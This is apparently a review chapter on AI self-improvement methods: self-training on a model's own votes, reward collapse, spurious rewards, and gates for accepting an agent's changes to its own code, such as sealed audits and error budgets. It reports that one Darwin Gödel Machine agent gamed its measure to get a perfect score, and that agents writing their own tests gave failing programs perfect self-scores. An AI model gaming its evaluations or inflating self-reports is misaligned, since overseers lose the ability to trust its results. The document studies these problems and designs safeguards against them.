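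He et al. found the same rise and fall with five intrinsic rewards, though the failures differed. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, since every extra word lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

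Models trained for 600 steps on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few questions without changing its general behaviour much. This makes TTRL safer on a small test set than as a general training method.

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent collapse by making it harder for a model to agree with itself. In one version, the model answers each question in two wordings, and the majority answer to each wording determines the reward for answers to the other. In another, the majority answer comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, so the model being trained can't immediately change it. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on a set of mathematics problems.

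| Reward during training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% |
| Two wordings | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% |
| Slowly updated copy | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% |

Both remedies did somewhat better than an ordinary vote on these tests, and training was more stable. The large gains on GSM8K probably overstate what the model learned. A model that solves 72% of MATH-500 should not fail most of GSM8K's easier problems, so it was probably giving its answers in a form that the marking program couldn't read. Neither remedy adds an external signal. If the model misunderstands some mathematics, it can give the same wrong answer to both wordings, and the slow copy may share the mistake.

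### Keeping more than one answer alive

Developers can also reward *exploration*, meaning that they add a term to training that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong that term must be. In their simplest case, a single question has $n$ possible answers, each answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and a term of strength $c$ pulls all the answers towards equal probability. The outcome depends on two limits:

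$$c_{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{n} \qquad\qquad c_{\text{high}} = \frac{n}{4(n-1)}$$

If exploration is below the lower limit, the policy almost always converges on whichever answer was most common at the start. Above the upper limit, it ends up giving every answer equally often, which is no use either. In between, the result depends on the starting probabilities. With ten possible answers, the limits are 0.1 and about 0.28, so the range between too little exploration and too much is narrow.

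Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration cannot correct a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike, because it never changes their ranking. In the earlier example, the right answer would remain among the samples, but the wrong answer at 45% would stay ahead of it at 40%.

They tested this by running TTRL on MATH-500 with a small model and a bonus for rare answers. The bonus prevented collapse and raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, but it lowered the accuracy of single answers. The bonus is therefore useful mainly if something better than a vote will choose among the answers, which for the coding agent could be the hidden tests.

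### What happens to confidence

A model can also become less trustworthy while its accuracy stays the same. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer 3,000 trivia questions, then trained it on all its answers, right and wrong. They repeated this for five rounds and measured the effect on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

Accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the model, which started out calibrated, became more confident by about 5 points relative to its accuracy. On the fifth of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Rescaling can correct the general rise in confidence, and Sumit and colleagues found a way to do it without knowing the right answers. But rescaling can't fix how the model ranks its answers by confidence, so someone who relies on its most confident answers is still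 worse off.

Training a model on its own answers doesn't have to make it more confident. If $p(y)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$, and the training answers are exact samples from $p$, the average direction of change is zero:

$$E_{y \sim p}\left[\nabla \log p(y)\right] = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

An answer that the model gives a probability of 60% makes up about 60% of the training data, so on average training should leave that probability unchanged. The standard procedure differed from this setup in two ways. It trained on each answer twice, which accounted for most of the sharpening, and its sampling method left out unlikely words. Over four rounds, the model's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, fell by 60%. When Sumit and colleagues removed both differences, entropy stayed flat, although they ran that version only once.

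The experiment did not use verdicts, so it shows how much can go wrong before the model starts choosing its own training data. In another single run, keeping only the 50% of answers in which the model was most confident made the overconfidence worse.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a related reason to doubt that the model learned from its own votes, although the doubled accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' study looks like strong evidence that it did. Shao, Li and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with several kinds of reward and measured the change in its MATH-500 score.

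| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

If rewarding answers by coin toss raises a model's score by 21.4 points and rewarding them by majority vote raises it by 27.1, at most about 6 points of the vote's gain can come from the information in the vote. Shao and colleagues found that such rewards often failed on Llama and OLMo models, and that TTRL also often failed when they tested it on other model families. Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards not based on true answers added at most 4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the model's training data ended.

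The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that this paper and similar ones understated what the models could do before training. According to Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a review of the paper, the starting score should have been 64.3%, not 49.4%. Random rewards would then have added only about 6 points, and true answers about 14. These gains are rough, because the trained models might also have scored higher under the conditions that gave 64.3%.

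It is still strange that random rewards help at all, since they favour right and wrong answers equally. Shao and colleagues' explanation is *clipping*, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change a probability. They argue that it tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. Before training, 65% of this model's answers on MATH-500 used Python code to work through the problem, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training, at least 90% used code. But if both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, so the switch to code can't explain the whole gain.

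Researchers have proposed several other explanations:

- The model may have seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- Stronger models may suffer less from random rewards, because they produce fewer wrong answers that can be rewarded by chance.
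- Clipping may act mainly on entropy, without carrying information about which answers are right, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes.

Leaked test questions can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers trained two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, and the earlier version's by 2.9. Mao and colleagues conclude that some models have abilities they don't yet use, and that random rewards can bring these out if the model has had enough earlier training and the prompt indicates the task. Much earlier versions barely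 improved even when only correct answers earned a reward. When the researchers replaced the questions with random text, one version could still improve a great deal if the prompt told it to solve a maths problem, but it hardly improved without that instruction.

They emphasise the best runs, one of which reached 80%. But identifying the best run requires knowing the right answers. Developers who don't know them could expect only the average gain, which was 4.5 points for that group of runs.

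A rise in accuracy after self-training is therefore not enough to show that the model's verdicts were any good. The coding agent's owners could repeat the training with the verdicts shuffled among the programs. If the model improves as much with shuffled verdicts, the original verdicts contributed nothing. The owners should also test a model from another family and use tasks written after the model's training ended.

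### When self-training works

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer the most direct theoretical defence of these methods. They start from a number that describes how decisive a model is:

$$\kappa = E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the model's most likely response to request $x$. If that response always has a probability of 50%, $\kappa$ is 2, and if it always has a probability of 0.1%, $\kappa$ is 1,000. Fu and colleagues prove that one round of training is unreliable when $\kappa$ is about as large as the number of training examples. With repeated rounds, the effect of a poor start shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples per round.

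The proof assumes that the model can represent the best policy for its reward. It also assumes that the most likely response always keeps some minimum probability and stays ahead of the second most likely by a fixed margin. Most importantly, it assumes that the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives its own response. This reward measures the model's confidence, whereas the original self-rewarding models wrote out a judgement of each answer.

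Neither this reward nor Fu and colleagues' definition of failure depends on whether the response is correct. A round fails on a request if the model gives its own most likely response a probability of 50% or less. By that standard, a model that gives the wrong answer to the second example question 99% of the time has succeeded. The theory explains why self-training can make a model stable and decisive, but whether the model also gets better depends on how often its most likely answer is right.

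Training a model on its own verdicts can be an efficient way to use them when they are reasonably good. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on solutions the models themselves had accepted. In most settings, a trained model giving one answer did better than the original model did when it generated several solutions and checked them at test time. Developers do the checking once, before training, so users benefit from it without having to wait.

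Self-training also works better when answers are easy to check. In experiments by He and colleagues, small models were trained on Countdown, a puzzle solved by finding a calculation that reaches a target number. Each model judged its own solutions. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered and true performance kept rising. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version, without that training, succeeded with only one of two judging prompts.

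A program can often do the checking instead of the model. In Absolute Zero, a self-play system that He and colleagues describe, a model learns programming without any tasks or solutions from people. Running the code supplies the correct results, and tests supply the reward. These checks don't become less reliable as the model improves, so they avoid the main cause of collapse. But they don't measure whether the tasks are worth learning, and a model that sets its own tasks could become very good at puzzles that are nothing like the bugs it will later need to fix.

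Self-play without such a check is riskier. In R-Zero, one model is rewarded for setting problems on which a second model is about 50% sure of its answer, and the second model learns from the majority vote among its own answers. These problems are good for learning because they are neither trivial nor hopeless, but the vote is also more likely to be wrong on them.

### Why a verifier needs reference solutions

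If poor verdicts limit self-training, developers might train the verifier first. An answer key can teach it whether a solution is wrong, but not where the mistake is, and a model needs to know where the mistake is to fix it. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get around this by using one model in two roles:

1. One copy of the model sees a problem, an attempted solution and a correct reference solution. It explains what is wrong with the attempt.
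2. A second copy sees only the problem and the attempt.
3. Training adjusts the second copy so that its feedback resembles the first copy's. The answer key provides an extra reward for correct verdicts.
4. During testing, the second copy works without reference solutions.

This works because a flaw is easier to find when the attempt can be compared with a correct solution. The untrained verifier's scores kept rising over repeated revisions while accuracy stalled. Training the verifier on the answer key alone helped only slightly.

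The benefit was largest on science questions that Qwen3-8B rarely or never got right. The model wrote an answer, then received feedback and revised it over several rounds.

| Verifier | Questions never solved before | Questions solved less than 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Untrained | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Trained with reference solutions | 21.0% | 42.4% |

Wu and Raghunathan then used the verifier to train the model that writes the solutions. They started from a version that standard training with an answer key could no longer improve. For comparison, they trained another copy using only its own feedback, without any reference solutions.

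| Training on mathematics problems | First answer correct | Correct after 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Feedback from the model itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Feedback from the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the gain came without reference solutions, so a model can learn a lot from its own criticism. But the answer key determined the reward in all three cases, so bad feedback could waste an attempt but could not earn a reward for a wrong answer.

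The name "self-trained" can therefore mislead, since the new information comes from reference solutions and an answer key. The coding agent's owners have something similar in the engineers' fixes for last year's bugs. They could show those fixes to one copy of the agent and train another copy to find the same faults without them. They would have to test how well the second copy does on bugs unlike last year's.

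### Self-reward fidelity

Zhu and colleagues propose a simple way to measure whether a model can still judge its own current answers. *Self-reward fidelity* compares the model's scores with those of a trusted judge. If both scores, $r(x,y)$ and $o(x,y)$, lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{fidelity} = E_{x,\,y}\left[1 - \left|o(x,y) - r(x,y)\right|\right]$$

where the answers $y$ come from the current version of the model. With yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share on which the two judges agree. For example, if the agent's verdicts match the hidden tests on 168 of 200 new programs, its fidelity is 84%, with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

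To see how much fidelity matters, Zhu and colleagues flipped some of the verdicts that Llama-3.1-8B learned from. The task was to give safe answers, and GPT-5 was the trusted judge. Initially, 89.9% of the model's answers were good.

| Fidelity at the start | Change in good answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no verdicts flipped) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
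| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

A fairly small loss of fidelity made the model get worse instead of better. The turning point differed for a smaller model, so 80% isn't a general threshold.

Much of the damage came from letting the judge change along with the policy. In a second version of the experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept the judge fixed after the first update. Fidelity, which was 72.1% at that point, fell by a further 0.1 points over the remaining rounds, compared with 12.8 points when the judge kept changing. The owners could therefore use a saved copy of the agent as the judge and replace it only after checking that the new version judges at least as well.

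Fidelity, like the share of correct verdicts, can be misleadingly high for a judge that approves everything. In this experiment, such a judge would have started with a fidelity of 89.9%, higher than the real judge's 84.8%.

### Warning signs during training

The owners can track several measurements at once by having each new version attempt the same 100 held-out tasks, eight times each. The figures below are invented but follow the pattern in the experiments.

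| Round | Programs the agent accepts | Programs that pass hidden tests | Different approaches among the eight | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 52% | 6.1 | 84% |
| 2 | 74% | 58% | 4.0 | 88% |
| 4 | 86% | 57% | 2.2 | 94% |
| 6 | 97% | 49% | 1.1 | 99% |

Going by the agent's own score would mean choosing round 6, which is the worst version. Round 2 does best on the hidden tests, although there are too few tasks to tell 58% from 57%. Round 4 looks like the worse choice based on the other columns. By then, the agent's confidence has grown by 6 points with no gain in accuracy, and it has lost almost half of its variety, which leaves less for a better verifier to choose from.

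Falling variety on its own is weaker evidence. He et al. found that entropy also fell during training with true answers, though more slowly. The base models they tested had higher entropy than their further-trained versions but collapsed sooner. But measuring variety requires no answer key, so the owners can do it after every update and run the hidden tests when variety drops quickly.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. If the owners use the hidden tests this way, the tests become part of the training procedure, even though no reward comes from them. The owners can then no longer say that the agent improved without an external signal.

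## Deciding whether to accept an agent's change to itself

An agent can also improve by rewriting the code around its model. Its owners can test each rewrite separately, then keep or undo it, so the rule for accepting changes matters a lot. Because most such changes can't be proven to be improvements, the rule has to be based on test results.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark scores. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each round works like this:

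1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
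5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

The last step is much looser than the gates described so far. A low score makes an agent less likely to become a parent, but doesn't remove it. This helped because the line of descent that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents, and a gate that accepted only improvements would have ended that line early. Zhang and colleagues also tested two variants, one that kept only the latest working agent and one in which the original agent made all the edits. Both did worse than the full system.

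After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. The gains partly carried over to other settings. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

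The Polyglot result also shows that choosing the best agent using a small test can overstate the improvement. The score had risen from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark.

In a side experiment meant to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't used, one agent got a perfect score by gaming the measure instead of solving the problem.

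The agents could not change the archive, the benchmark or the rule for choosing parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two later systems that vary this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the performance of an agent's descendants to guide the search. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task, which leaves little chance to test a change before the agent uses it.

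### AlphaEvolve and an evaluator that people write

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, keeps the evaluator separate from the code it changes. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Gemini models then propose edits, the function scores each new program, and programs that score well become material for further edits. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection in a population of programs.

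For some mathematical problems, the score is very close to the target. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for this case since Volker Strassen's method of 1969. Anyone can check the procedure and count the multiplications. On more than 50 open problems, the system matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also sped up the training of the language model it runs on, so it contributed to its own improvement. According to Google DeepMind's project update *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google has since deployed the resulting algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure.

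This approach works only where a program can grade the answer, which rules out tasks that need experiments by hand. Writing the evaluator can also take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. The evaluator stays fixed during each run, but people may have to revise it several times between runs before it rewards what they want. Novikov and colleagues also let users add a language model's grades for qualities such as simplicity, which brings back a judge that the programs could evolve to exploit.

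### When the agent writes its own tests

Many owners have no such function, and an agent that edits its own code can easily write tests too. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the agent controls both the code and the tests. They gave seven language models a weak program for playing an Atari video game and a starting set of tests. For ten rounds, each model read the program, tests and test results, then rewrote the program and tests.

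The agent's own tests gave it a score from 0 to 1. The researchers measured the real score by running the final program for 30 hidden episodes of the game, under conditions that differed from those the agent could observe. For example, the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

The results for GPT-5.5 without any protection were:

| Game | Score from its own tests | Real score | Random player | Human player |
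|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.00 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Pong | 1.00 | −21.0 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.00 | 271.8 | 148.0 | 1,668.7 |
| Seaquest | 1.00 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 42,054.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.00 | 879.0 | 307.3 | 6,951.6 |

GPT-5.5 gave a perfect score to its own Pong program, which lost every point and finished with −21, the worst possible result. Across all seven models and five games, every final program scored at least 0.70 on its own tests, but 15 of the 35 did worse than random play.

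Some agents never found a strategy that worked, and others found one but lost it in later edits. In one Breakout run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the pass rate on the agent's tests stayed near 100%. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because the program and the tests can be based on the same misunderstanding of the game.

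The experiment is a hard case because the agents had to discover the objective by trial and error and couldn't observe the conditions of the final evaluation. The coding agent's owners could at least describe the conditions that matter to them, but they wouldn't think of every one, and tests written by the agent are unlikely to cover a condition that neither the owners nor the agent has thought of.

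### Six conditions and a sealed audit

Guo and colleagues then compared six ways of handling the tests. The table gives real scores on Breakout for three of the models.

| Condition | What happens | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3-Flash | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | The agent edits the program and tests freely | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 19.1 ± 17.9 |
| Monotone | The agent may only make its tests stricter | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 9.3 ± 2.1 |
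| Discriminative | The new program must beat a trivial one | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 8.5 ± 6.1 |
| Endogenous gate | The agent's own tests decide, and the old program and tests stay if the new ones fail | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 7.6 ± 3.4 |
| Sealed audit | A hidden outside test decides, and the agent learns only the verdict | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 35.1 ± 26.0 |
| Leaky audit | The same, but the agent also sees the audit scores | 8.3 ± 1.3 | 28.0 ± 1.4 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |

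Stricter tests can still be tests of the wrong thing, and a program can beat a trivial opponent after losing most of its skill. The sealed audit, which Guo and colleagues call SEAL, instead compares the candidate directly with the current version. A fixed program runs both on hidden episodes that are separate from the agent's tests and from the final evaluation. If the current version scores $b$ and the candidate scores $c$, the audit accepts the candidate when

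$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min},\ \rho\,|b|)$$

Here $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set how much worse the candidate may score, which allows for chance variation in scores. For example, with $b = 14$, $\rho = 5\%$ and $\delta_{\min} = 0.5$, a candidate passes if it scores at least 13.3. The agent receives one bit, accept or reject. A rejection restores both the old program and the old tests, so the agent can't keep easier tests from a failed attempt.

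With the audit, GPT-5.5's mean score on Breakout rose from 7.4 to 15.2, and all six models improved. But each mean comes from only three random seeds, and the figure after ± is half the distance between the best and worst runs. GPT-5.5's scores with and without the audit almost certainly overlap, and Doubao's overlap a great deal. Gemini's gain is clearer, because every run with the audit must have beaten every run without it. The agreement among the models is better evidence that the audit helps than any single figure, though the size of the benefit remains very uncertain. If the audit did nothing and the comparisons were independent, all six models would improve only about one time in 64.

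The main comparison also didn't give every condition the same number of proposals. A pilot with four models did, and the average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with the endogenous gate and 15.4 with the sealed audit. The endogenous gate, which combines the agent's own tests with a rule for restoring the old version, therefore produced about four-fifths of the sealed audit's gain. In the main comparison, however, it helped only two of the five models with results. The pilot weakens the claim that self-written tests are useless for accepting changes, but the tests helped inconsistently.

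Outside Breakout, the audit improved the result in 9 of 12 comparisons, made no difference in 2 and made it slightly worse in 1. GPT-5.5's Pong score rose from −21 to −6, which is still a loss.

The audit score is a proxy for the real score. In a longer DeepSeek run, the audit accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates. This prevented another large fall, but the system never recovered its earlier best real score.

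### How well the evidence separates good changes from bad ones

Guo and colleagues derive a limit on how well any gate can decide from the evidence it has. Let $P_+$ be the probability distribution of the evidence when a change does no harm, and $P_-$ the distribution when the change makes the agent worse. The *total variation distance* between them, $\mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

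Suppose the gate accepts a change when the evidence falls in some set $A$. Its false-rejection rate $\alpha$ is the probability of rejecting a harmless change, and its false-acceptance rate $\beta$ is the probability of accepting a harmful one. Then

$$\alpha + \beta = \left(1 - P_+(A)\right) + P_-(A) = 1 - \left(P_+(A) - P_-(A)\right) \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

The last step holds because $P_+(A) - P_-(A)$ can't exceed the largest difference for any event. If the distance is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one is 40% or more. The owners can choose which error rate to keep lower. If they accept only 5% of harmful changes, they must reject at least 75% of harmless ones.

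If an agent always gives itself 1.00, its self-score has a distance of zero, and a gate that uses only that score can do no better than accepting changes at random. If the agent adds 50 more tests that nearly every version passes, the distance hardly grows. A smaller number of outside tests can increase it more if harmful changes often fail them.

This bound depends on the evidence, unlike the impossibility theorem for automatic gates, which depends on what a program can compute. Self-written tests can still be informative under this bound. The owners can estimate how informative they are by collecting past changes with known effects and comparing how often the good and bad ones passed the tests.

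### Luck, sample size and repeated tests

Even honest outside tests can mislead when an agent submits many candidates. Suppose it produces 20 new versions that all solve exactly 50% of the tasks in the long run, and the owners test each on 200 tasks. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.035$$

or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the middle. The best of the 20 versions will therefore look about 6.6 points better by luck alone. The coding agent's rise from 52 to 57 out of 100 is smaller than that, on half as many tasks.

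A larger test reduces the luck, but small gains need very large tests. Suppose the owners want to detect an improvement from 50% to 52%. They accept a 5% chance of approving a version that is no better, and want an 80% chance of approving one that really reaches 52%. If each version attempts its own sample of tasks, each needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.52 \times 0.48)}{(0.52 - 0.50)^2} \approx 7{,}700$$

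tasks. The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% and the 80%. For a gain of five points, about 1,200 tasks per version would be enough.

Testing both versions on the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed, because tasks with the same result for both don't affect the comparison. If the versions differ on 10% of the tasks, with 6% solved only by the new version and 4% only by the old one, about 1,500 shared tasks are enough to detect the two-point gain. But a coding agent often solves a task on one attempt and fails on the next, so two versions may differ on many more than 10% of the tasks.

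Repeated testing creates a further problem. Fifty useless edits, each tested on fresh tasks at the 5% level, give a probability of at least one false acceptance of

$$1 - 0.95^{50} = 92\%$$

The stated 5% may no longer hold if the same hidden tasks are used each time, even if the agent never sees them. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose the hidden test contains one of 100 possible tasks, and each of 100 candidates can solve only one task, different for each candidate. The first candidate has a 1% chance of passing. After 50 rejections, the next has a 2% chance, because the rejections have ruled out 50 tasks. If the agent submits all 100, one is certain to pass, although it is no better than the others.

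Lu also applies this reasoning to the sealed audit. Returning only one bit per round leaks less information, but ten rounds can still leak ten bits, so the guarantee requires either fresh tasks or an argument that the old ones remain valid.

### A budget for mistakes

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses both selection luck and repeated testing by using separate data to choose a candidate and to confirm it. The agent can try any number of versions on the development data, where luck may inflate the best score. The gate then freezes the chosen candidate and compares it with the current version on new confirmation data, where that luck no longer helps.

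They also set a limit $\delta$ on the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the score. Each confirmation test gets a share of this error budget. For test number $k$, one possible share is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

When the shares are added, each $-1/(k+1)$ cancels the first part of the next term, so the total approaches $\delta$ but never exceeds it. The chance of at least one false acceptance is no greater than the sum of the chances for each test. It therefore stays within the budget for any number of tests, even if the results influence what the agent proposes next, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

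The table below gives the thresholds for a total budget of 5%. The last column repeats the earlier calculation for detecting a rise from 50% to 52%.

| Confirmation test | Chance of error allowed | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 9,800 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 13,100 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 15,100 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 16,600 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 21,600 |

A rejected candidate also uses up its share. If the owners restart the count after a rejection, they lose the guarantee. Wu and colleagues' original schedule was $6\delta/(\pi^2 k^2)$, which gives the first three tests 3.0%, 0.76% and 0.34%. Owners who know they will run no more than 50 tests can allow 0.1% for each.

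The method requires a real improvement, whereas the sealed audit allows a small loss relative to the current version. If ten accepted changes each lost 5%, the final version would be about 40% worse than the first. Feng and colleagues call this kind of decline "bio-creep" in earlier research on medical software, which Wu and colleagues cite.

One experiment simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals for adjusting a numerical program. When a quick check on eight tasks determined whether to accept a change, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one that brought no improvement. With confirmation data and the error budget, no run did, and the final program solved 77.7% of its tasks instead of 75.8%, but this took about 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test on fresh data also avoided these errors, and it used fewer evaluations than the error budget and ended with a slightly better program.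 In this case the benefit came from the fresh data, and the error budget only increased the number of evaluations.

The budget did reduce errors in a second set of simulations, from 3–4% of runs to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that made no difference, and it also blocked some useful changes. In one setting, it accepted an average of 5.03 good changes per run, compared with 5.36 for the ordinary test. A weak but real improvement had a 29% chance of being accepted with a 5% threshold and less than a 5% chance with the threshold for the tenth test.

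Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a small image classifier. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 confirmation draws, and the gate accepted it. The second change scored 0.4 points better on the development data. On the confirmation data, the new version was right where the old one was wrong 401 times, and the old version was right where the new one was wrong 405 times, so the gate rejected the change. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but not how often it would make mistakes over a long period.

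The error budget covers only the score that the owners chose. Lu therefore adds an allowance $b$ for how much a gain on the tests might overstate the gain in real use. For $m$ paired tasks, an error limit $\delta$ and a smallest worthwhile gain $\tau$, the candidate passes if

$$\text{average measured gain} > \tau + b + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

With 10,000 tasks and an error limit of 2.5%, the last term is 2.7 percentage points. If the owners believe the tests could overstate the gain by 2 points, the candidate must beat the current version by more than 4.7 points, even with $\tau = 0$. Running more tests shrinks the last term but doesn't affect $b$, so the owners need separate evidence for $b$, such as a comparison of earlier test scores with results in use.

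### Finding solutions faster without reaching new ones

An accepted change can be a real improvement without letting the agent do anything new. Lu demonstrates this with a simple program-repair agent. Each program combines eight yes-or-no inputs in seven steps, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. The agent must find the program that matches a hidden table of results. After a wrong attempt, the verifier gives it one combination of inputs on which the program fails.

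One version of the agent ignores this feedback and tries the programs in order. The other skips every program that a previous counterexample has ruled out.

| Steps the agent may change | Tasks it can solve | Average verifier calls without feedback | Average calls with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| All seven | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

With all seven steps open, feedback cuts the number of calls from 1,094 to about 10, but both versions can solve the same 2,187 tasks. Computation falls by less, because the version with feedback still has to check which programs to skip. To go from 81 tasks to 2,187, somebody has to change the agent's permissions. Lu proves that some of the new tasks have no solution under the old permissions, so better search could not have solved them.

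A self-improvement loop with fixed permissions and a fixed verifier can become far more efficient, but it cannot go beyond what that verifier would already accept. To widen the range of what it can get accepted, the system needs either access that the old rules didn't allow or a verifier that accepts something new.

With feedback, wider permissions also lengthen the average search from 5.56 to 10.42 calls. A gate that allows only a few calls per task could therefore reject a change that makes many new tasks possible.

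When the coding agent's score rises from 52 to 57, the owners can give the old version 50 attempts at each newly solved task. If the old version sometimes succeeds, the new one has probably become better at finding solutions that the old one could already find. If the old version never succeeds, the result is less clear, because it might have succeeded with 500 attempts. Lu could settle the question only because every possible program was known.

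### An ordered checklist

The coding agent's owners could put the gate together in this order:

1. Fix the score, the tasks and the time limits in advance, as described earlier, and keep the hidden tasks, the gate's code and the record of attempts where the agent can't change them. For unusual work, agreeing on a useful score may take experts months.
2. Before the first proposal, choose the smallest gain worth having, the total chance of error and the number of confirmation tests. A smaller gain requires a much larger supply of tasks.
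3. Let the agent use its own tests and a development set to find candidates, and drop weak ones after a short trial. This saves money but loses some good versions. If the trial requires more than four successes in ten tasks, a version that solves half of all tasks will fail it 38% of the time.
4. Freeze one candidate and save a complete copy of the current version. The agent can't keep improving the candidate during the test, so it has to work on something else or wait.
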